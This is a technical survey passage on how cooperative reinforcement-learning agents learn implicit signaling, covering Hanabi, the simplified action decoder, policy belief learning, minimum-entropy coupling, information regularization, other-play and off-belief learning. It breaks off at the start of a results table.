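Agents can learn to signal without calculating beliefs. Suppose Ann and Ben train together on Hanabi, with the team's score as their only reward. Early on, Ann happens to hint "red" slightly more often when Ben's newest card is playable. Ben does a little better by playing that card after "red", so training strengthens this response. Ann then does better by saving "red" for playable cards, and the habit becomes a convention without either network having to compute a probability for any card.

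The process is fragile at the start, because a hint helps only once Ann gives it consistently and Ben responds to it. Neither gains from doing their part before the other does, and exploration makes it harder to get started.

### How random actions weaken a signal

Many learning agents use ε-greedy exploration. With probability ε the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes its greedy action, which is the one it currently rates highest. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Hengyuan Hu and Jakob Foerster, works out what this does to a partner's inferences. If Ann has |U| actions available, the probability that she takes action *u* in situation τ is

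π(u | τ) = (1 − ε) × 1[u is greedy in τ] + ε / |U|

The first term lets Ben rule out situations in which Ann would have preferred another action. The second term is the same in every situation, so it keeps all of them possible. At ε = 1, Ben learns nothing about Ann's private information from her action.

Suppose again that Ben's newest card is playable one time in four, and that Ann's greedy action is to hint "red" exactly when it is. She has ten actions and picks one at random 20% of the time, so she hints "red" 82% of the time when the card is playable and 2% of the time when it isn't. If she hints "red", Ben should put the chance that the card is playable at 93% instead of 100%. If she does anything else, he should put it at about 6% instead of zero. On average he learns 0.48 bits from her action, compared with 0.81 bits without exploration.

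Exploration makes rare messages harder to learn. If the card were playable only one time in 50, a "red" hint would raise the probability that it was playable to just 46%, because most "red" hints would be accidents. Ben would learn not to play the card, and Ann would have no reason to reserve the hint for when it was playable, even though the convention would work perfectly once she stopped exploring.

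One remedy is to stop exploring early. Hu and Foerster note that Bard and colleagues did this with one of their Hanabi agents, setting ε to zero after a short initial phase. This makes actions clear, but the agents keep whatever habits they have found by then.

Informing the receiver can also become pointless if he acts too randomly. Forkel and colleagues trained agents on a game in which Ann sees a pet and Ben guesses whether it is a cat or a dog, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. In one version, Ann can give up 8 points to show him the pet, or end the game and receive 1 point. She can also send either of two free signals, but these acquire no meaning when both players act randomly enough. Showing him the pet leaves 2 points if he always guesses correctly. If he errs more than one time in 20, she does better to end the game, and she learned to do so when training strongly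 rewarded randomness.

### The simplified action decoder

Hu and Foerster's method, the simplified action decoder (SAD), separates exploring from informing. On each of her turns in training, Ann's network produces two actions:

- The environment action, which may be random. The game carries it out, and Ben sees it as usual.
- The greedy action. It has no effect on the game, but Ben's network receives it as an extra input at the next step.

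Ben can therefore learn what Ann's preferred actions mean while she is trying out others. In the example, the extra input is "red" exactly when his card is playable, whatever she actually does. After training, the agents stop exploring, so Ann always takes her preferred action. Ben's program copies the action he sees into the extra input, so the players share no additional information in real games.

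Unlike the Bayesian action decoder, SAD needs no shared random seed or public belief, but Ben must be able to see which action Ann took. If he can see only the action's effects, Hu and Foerster suggest training a network to infer the action from them, though they did not try this.

The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action. Its input passes through one ordinary layer and two LSTM layers, which have a memory, all 512 units wide. One output estimates the value of the situation, and another estimates how the available actions compare. Value decomposition combines the players' estimates. The input includes card probabilities based on the literal content of hints, but the network has to learn any further inferences. In some runs, Hu and Foerster also trained it to predict whether each of its own cards was playable, discardable or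 not certain to be either. One machine with two graphics processors ran 6,400 games at a time.

In the small matrix game that rewards a code, SAD averaged 9.97 out of 10 points, while the same kind of learner without the extra input averaged about 9.5. Hu and Foerster then tested SAD on Hanabi with two to five players, training 13 agents for each method and team size.

The table also includes two later methods that do not show partners the greedy action. Both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), the network that estimates values during training can see every hand, whereas Forkel and colleagues' agents train without this information.

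| Average score in self-play | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 | 23.02 | 21.99 | 20.60 |
| Value decomposition | 23.83 | 23.71 | 23.03 | 21.18 |
| SAD | 23.87 | 23.69 | 23.27 | 22.06 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.02 | 23.56 | 22.78 | 21.47 |
| PPO with shared value estimates (2021) | 23.89 | 23.77 | 23.57 | 23.04 |
| Independent PPO (Forkel and colleagues) | 24.51 | 24.76 | 24.59 | 24.09 |

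SAD's extra input helped less than one would expect from the argument for it. Hu and Foerster describe the gains over value decomposition as significant with two, four and five players, but judging by their standard errors, only the five-player gain is clear. With five players, SAD achieved a perfect score in 7.2% of games, compared with 2.3% for value decomposition. It gained nothing with three players. Predicting cards helped with two players but hurt with three or more.

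The gains may be small because the exploration rates were low. They were at most 10%, and far lower in most games, so agents without the extra input also saw mostly greedy actions. Better training in general accounts for more of the progress than the extra input does. With five players, the best earlier learning agent averaged 16.80 points. Hu and Foerster's best independent Q-learner, which had a memory but no extra input, averaged 21.29, and their best SAD agent averaged 23.01.

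The PPO results show that agents can learn informative actions without seeing what their partners would have preferred, even when training encourages some randomness. When Forkel and colleagues raised the training bonus for randomness fivefold, the average two-player score fell only from 24.51 to 24.48, provided the agents always took their most probable action after training. The bonus has a much larger effect on how well agents play with unfamiliar partners.

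Five-player agents trained this way still score lower than the hat-guessing bot. Hu and Foerster suggest SAD falls short because it does not deliberately explore different conventions. Showing Ben the greedy action helps him learn Ann's current code but does not help the pair find a better one.

### Catching an evader twice as fast

When rewards are rare, exploring agents may never succeed often enough to learn anything. Grupen and colleagues faced this problem with three pursuers chasing a faster evader. The pursuers earned 50 points for a capture and lost 0.1 for every other step. The arena wrapped around at its edges, so the evader could neither escape for good nor run into a corner. The evader followed a fixed rule that steered it toward wide gaps between pursuers. Each pursuer trained its own network, which used everyone's position to choose a direction to move.

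The pursuers learned through a curriculum with two parts. They started out 1.2 times as fast as the evader, and Grupen and colleagues lowered this ratio in steps of 0.1 until it reached 0.4. At the beginning of training, the pursuers ran straight at the evader instead of following their own networks, which learned from the recorded chases. This gave each pursuer some successful experience before it had to coordinate. Pursuers trained with only one part of the curriculum, or neither, failed to learn to work as a team.

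After the full curriculum, pursuers could catch the evader while moving at half its speed. Grupen and colleagues compared them with three alternatives, all of which failed once the pursuers' speed fell to 80% of the evader's:

- Greedy pursuers ran straight at the evader and ignored one another.
- Pincer pursuers followed a hand-written strategy that used the evader's own rule to surround it.
- Partially sighted pursuers had the same curriculum but could not see their teammates. They learned fixed roles, with each approaching from its own angle.

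Grupen and colleagues measured the average mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's action at the next step. It reached as much as 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 bits for the alternatives. For the fully trained pursuers, it rose as they became slower and the task became harder.

### Signaling or reacting to visible positions

The partially sighted pursuers are the best evidence that seeing teammates mattered. They had the same training but could not adjust to one another during a chase, and they failed at speeds where the others succeeded. This is evidence of positive listening, but it does not show that any pursuer moved in order to inform the others.

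The pursuers had little to communicate, because they could all see the evader and one another. A pursuer's only private information was what it would do next, and it would reveal some of that just by chasing competently. The fully trained pursuers sometimes moved away from the evader to keep their formation, which Grupen and colleagues take as encouraging evidence of implicit communication. But keeping a formation also blocks escape routes, so it would be useful even if teammates could not see it. A better test would check whether pursuers take different paths when they are trained with teammates who cannot see them.

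The influence measure cannot settle the question. Grupen and colleagues found that it rose slightly at low speeds even for greedy pursuers, which ignored one another, and they called this "phantom coordination". The pursuers had formed a temporary triangle, and the evader zigzagged inside it. Since all three were following the same evader, their movements could be related without any of them influencing another. Some of the 0.375 bits may also come from pursuers responding to the same evader.

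Grupen and colleagues define an implicit signal as one that an agent's physical position generates and other agents detect, whether or not the agent intends it. Their pursuers meet this definition, but so would any agents that merely avoid collisions. The experiments show that the pursuers react skillfully to visible positions, but not whether they also shaped their movements to be informative.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) later introduced a more direct test of whether agents depend on one another. The agents' decisions pass through estimates that people can read, such as which way a teammate is facing. Overwriting these estimates did much more harm to agents that coordinated than to agents that acted independently. This test, too, covers only the receiver of a signal.

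Similar teamwork can develop without anyone calling it communication. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three simulated pursuers learned to take turns attacking. One sped up to make the first attempt while the other two approached more slowly, ready to try if it missed. The pursuers seldom surrounded the target, possibly because it was confined to a smaller area than they were.

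The review *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that agents themselves have to learn which changes in the environment are signals and which are side effects of a partner's work.

### Pointing, guiding and pushing

Signaling is easier to recognize when one agent knows something that another needs. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, placed agents on a simulated plane with colored landmarks. An agent could have a private goal that required a different agent to go to a particular landmark. The agents normally used a message channel with up to 20 symbols, but in some experiments Mordatch and Abbeel disabled it. What the agents did instead depended on what they could observe:

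- When they could see where others were looking, the agent that knew the goal looked at the landmark, and its partner went there.
- When they could see positions but not gaze, the agent that knew the goal went to the landmark itself and so guided its partner there. It received no explicit reward for going.
- When the partner could see neither, the agent that knew the goal pushed it to the landmark.

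Of these behaviors, guiding is the clearest example of implicit communication. Gaze is closer to a message channel because it doesn't move anything, although some goals in the study did require an agent to look at a landmark. An agent that pushes its partner to the right place doesn't need to tell it anything.

Mordatch and Abbeel illustrated these strategies with pictures and video but did not report how often they arose or how well they worked. Their differentiable simulator also gave them an advantage over ordinary trial and error, because training could pass gradients through the physics from one agent's movements to another's. In more complex settings, they also rewarded agents for predicting one another's goals.

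More recent work has used more realistic bodies, but has often left less of the signaling to emerge from training. *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) combined imitation with reinforcement learning to produce accurate, natural-looking pointing in a physics simulation, but the designers had decided in advance that the agent should point. In *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025), a humanoid robot learned to carry objects with a person while sensing only its own joints. It followed the person's lead when a force acted on its hand or arm, but held steady when the force was on its torso or legs.

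Chauhan and Bera (2026) studied how physical contact affects the need for messages in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*. They used three simulated tasks in which one agent saw which of four targets was correct and the other had to act on that information. They trained each type of team 25 times.

| Success rate | No messages | Learned two-bit messages | Hand-written two-bit messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone and a ground vehicle, with no contact | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
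| Two robot arms holding a bar, with one arm unable to sense the bar or its partner's hand | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 |
| Two humanoids carrying an object by fixed handles | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The humanoids did not need messages, and Chauhan and Bera conclude that their bodies already carried the information. They may be right, but a humanoid that knew the target could also have pulled its partner along, much as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents pushed theirs. Chauhan and Bera also did not test the arms with the bar visible to both, so they did not measure how much the bar's movement would have conveyed.

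The arms show that a message channel does not guarantee a code will emerge. Two bits were enough for the hand-written code, yet teams using learned messages did not do significantly better than silent teams. When Chauhan and Bera started training with a receiver that already understood the hand-written code, success with learned messages rose to 0.857. These teams also started with trained movements and had twice as much training in total, so the receiver's understanding may not explain the whole improvement.

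## Paying for informative actions with task reward

The most informative action is not always the best one for the task. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* shows this with a penny-matching game that Gossner and colleagues solved in 2003.

Ann knows a random sequence of heads and tails in advance, and Ben does not. In each round both guess the next coin, and the team scores a point only if both are right. If Ann always guesses correctly, Ben learns nothing about later coins and the team averages half a point per round. According to *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (2011), the team averages about 0.8 points with the best strategy, in which Ann sometimes guesses wrong on purpose to inform Ben.

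Some of these wrong guesses lose the team no points. Ann knows Ben's strategy, so she knows when he is about to guess wrong. The team cannot score in that round, so she can use her guess purely as a signal. If Ben would have guessed right, her wrong guess loses the team a point. Agents that learn by trial and error have trouble learning to signal this way, because they lose the point immediately and benefit only after the partner has learned to read the signal.

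### Rewarding a partner's better beliefs

Policy belief learning (PBL), which Zheng Tian and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions*, gives agents a bonus for improving a partner's beliefs. Each agent has a belief network, which estimates the partner's private information from the partner's past actions and other public events. A policy network then chooses an action based on that estimate and what the agent itself can see. Training has four steps:

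1. Train an initial policy that ignores the partner.
2. Have the agents play together, and train the belief network to predict each agent's private information from its actions.
3. Keep the belief network fixed and train the policy on the task reward plus the bonus.
4. Return to step 2, because the new policy has changed what the actions mean.

If Ann's private information is *x*, her reward for an action is

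r = r_task + α ln [b_new(x) / b_best(x)]

Here b_new(x) is the probability that Ben's belief network gives to *x* after her action, b_best(x) is the highest probability it had given to *x* before, and the weight α sets the size of the bonus. The training program can access Ben's beliefs to calculate the bonus. After training, the agents no longer need the bonus, and each acts only on what it can observe.

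Suppose Ann holds one of four equally likely cards. An informative action would immediately lose the team 0.4 points but raise Ben's probability for her true card from 0.25 to 0.8. The bonus before weighting is ln 3.2, or about 1.16. At α = 0.5 it is worth 0.58 points, more than the 0.4 lost. The informative action is the better choice for Ann when α exceeds about 0.34.

Comparing with the best belief so far prevents Ann from earning the same bonus twice. If a confusing action later lowers Ben's probability from 0.8 to 0.4, she loses 0.69 before weighting, and she gets nothing for restoring it to 0.8.

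### Buying information that the partner cannot use

The bonus depends on how much Ben learns, whether or not it helps him. Suppose he will choose the right response once his probability for Ann's card passes 0.7. That probability is already 0.8, and Ann could raise it to 0.99 by giving up another 0.5 points. The bonus for doing so is 0.21 before weighting, so at α = 0.5 she declines. At α = 5 the weighted bonus is 1.07 points, so she gives up the 0.5 points even though the extra certainty does not change what Ben does.

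The logarithm can also overvalue information when Ben is very unsure. Raising his probability from 1% to 2% earns as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, although he would rarely act on a 2% chance.

Even a weight of α = 0.5 can be too high. If Ben's only task is to name Ann's card, and the team earns *v* points when he is right, then raising his chance from 0.25 to 0.8 is worth 0.55*v*. This justifies a loss of 0.4 only if *v* is more than about 0.73, but at this weight the bonus makes Ann accept the loss regardless of *v*.

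In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues started with the weight α at 5 and gradually lowered it. A high weight early on lets agents practice reading informative actions before those actions produce a net gain in task reward. As the weight falls, the task reward has more influence over which signals the agents keep using.

### Results in a matrix game and in bridge

PBL nearly reached the best possible score in the matrix game used to test the Bayesian action decoder. While Ben still answers at random in that game, Ann's safe action earns about two points more than revealing her card. Fully revealing the card would earn a bonus of ln 2, or 0.69, so weighting the bonus by about 2.9 would make up the difference, provided Ben's belief network could already infer the card from her action.

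Bridge is a harder test. Two partners with 13 cards each bid on how many tricks they will win and which suit will be trumps. Each bid must be higher than the last, and the final bid becomes their contract. A bid that describes a hand therefore uses up room for later bids, and it can commit the pair to a contract that they cannot make. Tian and colleagues simplified the game by having the opponents always pass. They tested PBL on 30,000 deals and compared it with versions that lacked some of its parts:

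- Agents that ignored their partners learned faster at first but soon stopped improving. PBL overtook them after about 400 training updates.
- Agents with a belief network but no bonus also started faster, then improved more slowly than PBL.
- Agents whose belief network was trained only once did worse than those that kept alternating between belief and policy training.
- Agents that remembered only the latest bid did worse than those that remembered them all. They averaged 0.065, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible score and the initial policy averaged 0.038.

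The version without the bonus used the same networks and training schedule as PBL, so the comparison is good evidence that the bonus helped, though not that PBL is the best bidding program. An earlier method, penetrative Q-learning, used a hand-written rule to select contracts and did much worse without it. Tian and colleagues left such aids out of PBL because they wanted a general method, but suggest that PBL could reach state-of-the-art performance with them.

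The resulting convention is easy to interpret. Bridge players often measure a hand's strength by counting four points for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack. When an agent opened with "one spade", it had on average 4.5 points in spades and just over two in each other suit. Its partner's belief network estimated 4.6 for spades. In one deal, a player with only two hearts bid to win 12 of the 13 tricks with hearts as trumps, because its partner had bid hearts twice.

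Tian and colleagues also tested a task in which signaling did not reduce the reward. A guide knew which of three landmarks a listener had to reach, and the reward depended only on the listener's distance from that landmark. With the bonus, the guide went to the landmark and the listener learned to follow. Without it, the listener ignored the guide and went to the middle of the three landmarks. The bonus therefore helped the agents discover a signal rather than compensating them for lost reward.

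In this experiment each agent trained its own belief network, and the guide used its network to estimate what the listener would conclude. This worked even though the two networks had learned from different data.

### Markov coding games

A sender may also need to convey something unrelated to its task, as in the pole-balancing and Pong experiments described earlier. Sokota and colleagues call this problem a Markov coding game. The receiver sees the sender's whole sequence of states and actions before guessing the message. Together the two maximize

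E[R + ζ × 1(correct guess)]

where R is the total task reward and the last factor is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The message priority ζ is the number of points that a correct guess is worth.

In the earlier example with actions worth 4, 3 and 0 points, signaling is worthwhile when ζ exceeds 1. But agents may fail to learn to signal, however large ζ is. If the sender first learns always to take the 4-point action, the receiver has no reason to attend to the sender's actions, and then the sender has no reason to signal. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

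Sokota and colleagues' method, MEME, avoids this problem by training the sender for the task first and adding the messages afterwards. The first stage uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being random as well as for doing well:

maximize E[Σ (rₜ + λ H(aₜ | sₜ))]

H(aₜ | sₜ) is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in state sₜ. The temperature λ sets how much reward the policy will give up for randomness. When λ is low, the policy varies its actions mainly where they are about equally good, and as λ rises, it also takes worse ones.

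In the second stage, the message determines choices that the policy would otherwise make at random. Before each action, the sender's program builds a table of joint probabilities for messages and actions, called a coupling. The row totals must match the receiver's current beliefs about the message, and the column totals the policy's action probabilities. Many tables meet these conditions, and a minimum-entropy coupling is one with the lowest joint entropy. Mutual information equals H(message) + H(action) − H(message, action), and the totals fix the first two terms, so the table with the lowest joint entropy makes the action as informative as possible about the message.

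Suppose there are two equally likely messages, and the policy goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. The minimum-entropy coupling is:

| | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Message 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

With message 1, Ann always goes left. With message 2, she goes right 60% of the time. If Ben sees her go right, he knows she has message 2. If she goes left, his probability for message 1 rises to 71%. On average he learns 0.40 bits. If she had gone left 70% of the time with either message, he would have learned nothing.

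Ben has the same policy and coupling program, so he can reconstruct the table and update his beliefs. Ann and Ben then build a new table for the next action. If Ann went left and the policy again favors left by 70% to 30%, the new table assigns left entirely to message 1 and right almost entirely to message 2. After two such actions, Ben can identify the message 99% of the time.

### Why the expected return stays the same

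The column totals ensure that, averaged over the messages, Ann still goes left 70% of the time. Her average action probabilities match the original policy in every other state she reaches too, so each possible course of the episode is as likely as before, and the expected return is the same.

This guarantee holds only on average. If going right is worse for the task, Ann earns less reward when she sends message 2 than when she sends message 1. The guarantee also compares Ann's return with that of the randomized policy from the first stage, not with the best policy for the task, so it leaves out the reward the team gave up for the signal when the designer set the temperature.

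The game with actions worth 4, 3 and 0 points shows that MEME can be inefficient, because it gives up task reward for randomness in general, and some of that randomness loses a lot of reward for the information it conveys. At a temperature of 1, the policy takes the three actions 72%, 27% and 1% of the time and averages 3.68 points. The coupling then lets the receiver guess correctly 78% of the time. A sender that mixed only the two better actions could achieve 82% for the same loss of task reward. The temperature has to rise to about 3.1 for the receiver always to be right. The policy then takes the worthless action 14% of the time and averages 3.09 points, whereas the direct code from the earlier example averages 3.5.

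### Tests on a grid, Cartpole and Pong

Sokota and colleagues compared MEME with ordinary reinforcement learning on a 4 × 4 grid. The sender had eight steps to reach the opposite corner, which takes at least six. Only 20 routes take six steps, so a sender with many possible messages also has to use the spare steps. The ordinary reinforcement learning agent had a receiver that always made the best possible guess. With 8 or 32 messages, both methods did about as well as possible. With 128, ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed the message only slightly more than half the time, while MEME still did about as well as possible.

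A likely reason is that a signal's value depends on what the sender would have done if it had a different message to send. Ordinary reinforcement learning evaluates actions one situation at a time and does not account for this. MEME handles all the messages together when it builds each table.

There are more than 10⁷⁷ possible black-and-white images of 256 pixels, so MEME needed a further approximation to send them through Cartpole (the pole-balancing task) and Pong. It divided each image into blocks and used each action to send information about the block that the receiver was least sure of. When the environment replaced 5% of the actions with random ones, the image sent through Cartpole was barely worse at one of the temperatures tested, and the Pong sender still won about 80% of its games. The messages were unrelated to either game, so these experiments show how much a sender can convey,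 but not how much a teammate would gain from knowing it.

### More efficient couplings

Nobody knows a fast way to find an exact minimum-entropy coupling for large tables. Compton (2025) explains in *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* that the best earlier guarantee for a fast algorithm with two distributions was a joint entropy within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. Any excess entropy is information the receiver doesn't get, and a choice between two actions carries at most one bit. Compton proved that an algorithm can get within any chosen margin of the minimum in polynomial time, but the running time grows very quickly as the margin shrinks, so the result is mainly theoretical.

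Using the structure of long messages has brought practical improvements. MEME's block method assumes that the parts of a message are independent, but in text each word depends on the words before it. In *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024) developed a method that works through a message from the beginning and backtracks if later evidence contradicts an earlier part. They sent text from the language model GPT-2 through Cartpole and Pong. Their method and one that treated all tokens as equally likely both kept perfect game scores, but theirs encoded the text much more efficiently. Assuming the wrong distribution of messages also removes the guarantee that the expected return will stay the same.

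Sam Sokota and colleagues also found a way to use randomness that a coupling would otherwise waste. Suppose a policy takes three actions with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the sender has to convey a yes-or-no answer, with both answers equally likely. The coupling uses either of the first two actions for "yes" and the third for "no", so the choice between the first two gives the receiver no information. Their technique, called merging, uses that choice to send another part of the message without further reducing the task reward.

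### How the price rises with the amount of information

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025) studied receivers that see only how the state changes, not which actions the sender takes. They calculated the maximum rate of communication when the sender must keep its average reward at or above a given minimum. The relationship is concave, so as the sender gives up more reward, each additional point adds less information. A sender that always takes the same action in a given state cannot communicate anything, because its actions do not depend on the message.

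They also trained a practical code on a small game called Catch the Ball. Sending 0.2 bits per step without errors reduced the average reward from 1.66 to 1.5, a loss of 0.8 points per bit. When they allowed one error in 10,000 bits, the reward was 1.6, a loss of only 0.3 points per bit. Agents may therefore give up much less reward to communicate when the task can tolerate occasional errors.

Ebrahimi, Chen and Khisti (2024), in *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck*, found a similar trade-off in a grid world with 512 possible messages. Raising the temperature made the agent take longer to reach its goal but helped the receiver identify the message. In their version, the sender received only a compressed signal about the message at each step. Heavier compression slowed the receiver's progress, so extra randomness in the actions helps only if the sender has enough information to encode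 in them.

### Revealing or hiding a goal without a partner

PBL needs a model of the partner's beliefs, and MEME needs a receiver that knows the sender's policy. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent to be informative without either. Their objective is

E[r] + βI

where I is the mutual information between the agent's goal and its behavior. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding it. If observers can see actions, I can measure how much each action reveals about the goal, given the agent's current state. If they can see only states, it can measure how much those states reveal.

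Strouse and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with possible goals in the top left and top right corners. With a positive β, Ann moved toward the correct side immediately. With a negative β, she went up as far as she could before turning. Both routes were equally short, so neither reduced her reward. They then trained Ben, who had to work out the goal by watching her. He took about 30% longer to reach it when she had learned to hide it than when she had learned to reveal it.

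In a second game, Ann needed a key to open one of two doors. Taking the key for a particular door revealed her goal, while a master key opened both doors but was farther away. With a negative β, she learned in about half of the training runs to fetch the master key, giving up reward to hide her goal. With a positive β, she took the shortest route, which already revealed her goal, so the experiments don't show an agent giving up reward to reveal its goal.

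Mutual information is an upper limit on what Ben could learn, and he may not be able to decode all of it. Pointing toward the goal and pointing away from it, if equally easy, have the same mutual information with the goal, but a person would probably misread the second. PBL rewards only the information that the partner's belief network extracts. Strouse and colleagues' method is more useful when training with a partner would be expensive or dangerous.

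### Setting the price

Signaling does not reduce task reward when the team would do equally well with any of several actions. A designer can test for this by adding a small reward for randomness during training and checking whether the task score falls. If it does not, a coupling between messages and actions can encode messages in the choice among those actions. Agents that learn by trial and error may still need a temporary bonus to discover a shared code.

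When one action is clearly best, an agent that chooses an informative action instead gives up the difference in value between the two. This is worthwhile if the partner's better decisions gain the team more than that. If the partner acts in the same task, the team's reward already includes the gain, so the designer does not need to estimate it separately. A bonus for informative actions can start high and fall to zero during training. The designer can then compare several starting weights for the bonus by the team's task score alone.

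If the message is about something outside the task, the designer has to choose ζ directly by deciding how much task reward a correct guess is worth. The designer then trains policies at several temperatures and picks the one with the highest total of task reward plus ζ times the receiver's accuracy. Suppose reaching 90% accuracy lowers task reward by 0.5 points and reaching 100% lowers it by 2. The last ten percentage points of accuracy then require giving up 1.5 points of task reward, which is worthwhile only if ζ is more than 15.

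These calculations should model the partner the team will actually have. A partner who cannot read the signal gains nothing from it, but the team still gives up task reward to send it.

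## Working with partners who were not trained together

Agents can score almost perfectly in self-play with a convention that fails with a partner trained separately, because that partner may have learned a different convention that works equally well. Suppose one agent, Ann, learned that "red" means "play your newest card", while another, Carl, learned in a separate run that "red" means "discard your newest card". Each does well with a copy of itself, but when they play together, Carl discards the cards that Ann signals it to play.

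Researchers use cross-play to measure how well agents work with partners they were not trained with. They train several teams separately, pair agents from different teams, and compare these pairs' average score with the original teams' average in self-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained with the simplified action decoder averaged 23.97 points in two-player Hanabi with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

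Some methods aim at zero-shot coordination, where designers agree on a training method in advance but share nothing else, and their agents must cooperate from the first game. In ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be a person or an agent built with any method.

### The Cat and Dog game

The pet-guessing game described earlier, known as Cat and Dog, isolates the problem. In Hu and colleagues' original version, Ann sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Ben's guess again earns the team 10 points if right and loses it 10 if wrong. Ann can turn on a light that Ben can see or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier and show him the animal, or end the game and earn the team 1 point. If she does not end it, Ben can take half a point instead of guessing.

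Revealing the animal always earns the team 5 points, because Ben then guesses correctly. If Ann and Ben share a code for the light, the team earns 10. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, and if they use different ones, they lose 10 every time.

Let *p* be the probability that they share a code. If Ben always guesses, signaling with the light earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

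This exceeds 5 only if *p* is greater than 0.75. Two strangers who each picked a code by coin flip would average zero.

A designer who knows which code is more common can adopt it, and then needs more than 75% of partners to use it. Two agents drawn at random from a population need a larger majority. If a fraction *x* of the population uses "on means cat" and the rest use the opposite, two random agents agree with probability x² + (1 − x)², which exceeds 0.75 only when more than about 85% of the population uses the same code.

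When Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by ordinary self-play, every pair learned to use the light. In cross-play, about half the pairings earned 10 points and the others lost 10.

### Removing conventions that depend on labels

Other-play, a training method from 2020, addresses such codes. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are relabelings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. The agent then learns to do well with partners who might use any relabeled version of its own policy.

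Cat and Dog stays the same game if "cat" and "dog" are swapped throughout. An agent that uses "on means cat" must therefore expect its partner to use "on means dog" half the time. Signaling with the light then earns zero on average, so the agent learns to reveal the animal instead.

The five colors in Hanabi are interchangeable too, so other-play rules out giving "red" a meaning that "blue" doesn't have. It still allows conventions based on rank, because the ranks are not interchangeable. Hu and colleagues found that other-play agents consistently used rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. This gave them a cross-play average of 21.77 points, but they averaged only 4.05 with an agent that used color hints for the same purpose. Other-play therefore helps most when the partner has also trained with it. It also requires the designer to be able to list the symmetries.

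### How off-belief learning works

Off-belief learning, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, needs no list of symmetries. An agent trained this way interprets past actions as if a fixed policy, π₀, had produced them, while expecting everyone to follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. Suppose Ann has observed τ and is considering action *a*. Its value is

Q(a | τ) = Σ B₀(s | τ) × Q₁(s, a)

The sum covers every situation *s* that Ann might be in. B₀(s | τ) is the probability of that situation if all players had followed π₀ so far, and Q₁(s, a) is the expected reward from taking *a* there if all players follow π₁ afterwards. The new policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where *T* is a temperature. As *T* approaches zero, the policy takes only the actions with the highest Q.

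At the first level, π₀ chooses actions at random. In Cat and Dog, a random player would be equally likely to turn on the light for either animal, so Ben learns nothing from the light. Guessing would average zero points, so he takes the half point instead. Ann can work this out, so she expects 0.5 points from turning on the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from revealing the animal, and she chooses to reveal it.

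An off-belief agent can give up points to inform a partner because it treats the partner's future actions differently from past ones and expects a sensible response. In an older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, each agent learns the best response to a partner one level below. A first-level Ann would expect Ben to act at random even after seeing the animal. She would then expect revealing it to average −4.8 points, so she would end the game for 1 point instead.

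Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given π₀ and temperature, off-belief learning has exactly one solution. The beliefs come from π₀, so they do not change as π₁ improves. One can therefore solve for π₁ by working backward from the last move of the game. In self-play, the beliefs change along with the policy, so several codes can be equally good solutions.

Repeating the process gives further levels, each using the previous level's policy as its π₀. Suppose Ben points out that one of Ann's cards is green. At the first level, she learns only the hint's literal content. At the second level, she assumes the hint came from a first-level player, who tends to share useful facts, so the card is more likely to matter now. If Ben passes up a move that looks good to her, she can also infer that he probably knows a reason not to make it.

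### Training with imagined hands

Hanabi is too large to solve backwards from the last move, so Hu and colleagues approximated the method with two neural networks:

1. Agents play many games using π₀. A belief network learns to predict a player's hand from what that player has observed.
2. Training of π₁ begins. When Ann takes an action in a training game, the program draws an imagined hand for her from the belief network and applies the same action to it.
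3. In the imagined game, Ben replies using the current version of π₁, and play continues to Ann's next turn.
4. The program adds the rewards from these two moves to the network's estimate of what will follow. It then adjusts the value of Ann's original action toward this total.
5. When π₁ has stopped improving, it becomes π₀ for the next level.

The imagined hand prevents private codes. Suppose Ben has started to hint "red" mostly when Ann's newest card is playable. In ordinary training, Ann would play the card, succeed and learn the code. In the imagined game, her newest card could be any card consistent with a "red" hint from a player who hints at random, so playing it usually fails.

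Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary learners given the literal card probabilities as an input would still develop conventions, and the input would lose its original meaning.

### The price of reading hints literally

Hu and colleagues trained five agents at each level and tested them in two-player Hanabi under strict scoring, both in cross-play and with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot was one of the other-play agents, Color Bot had received extra reward for color hints early in training, and Clone Bot had learned to imitate human players from games on an online platform.

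| Average score | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
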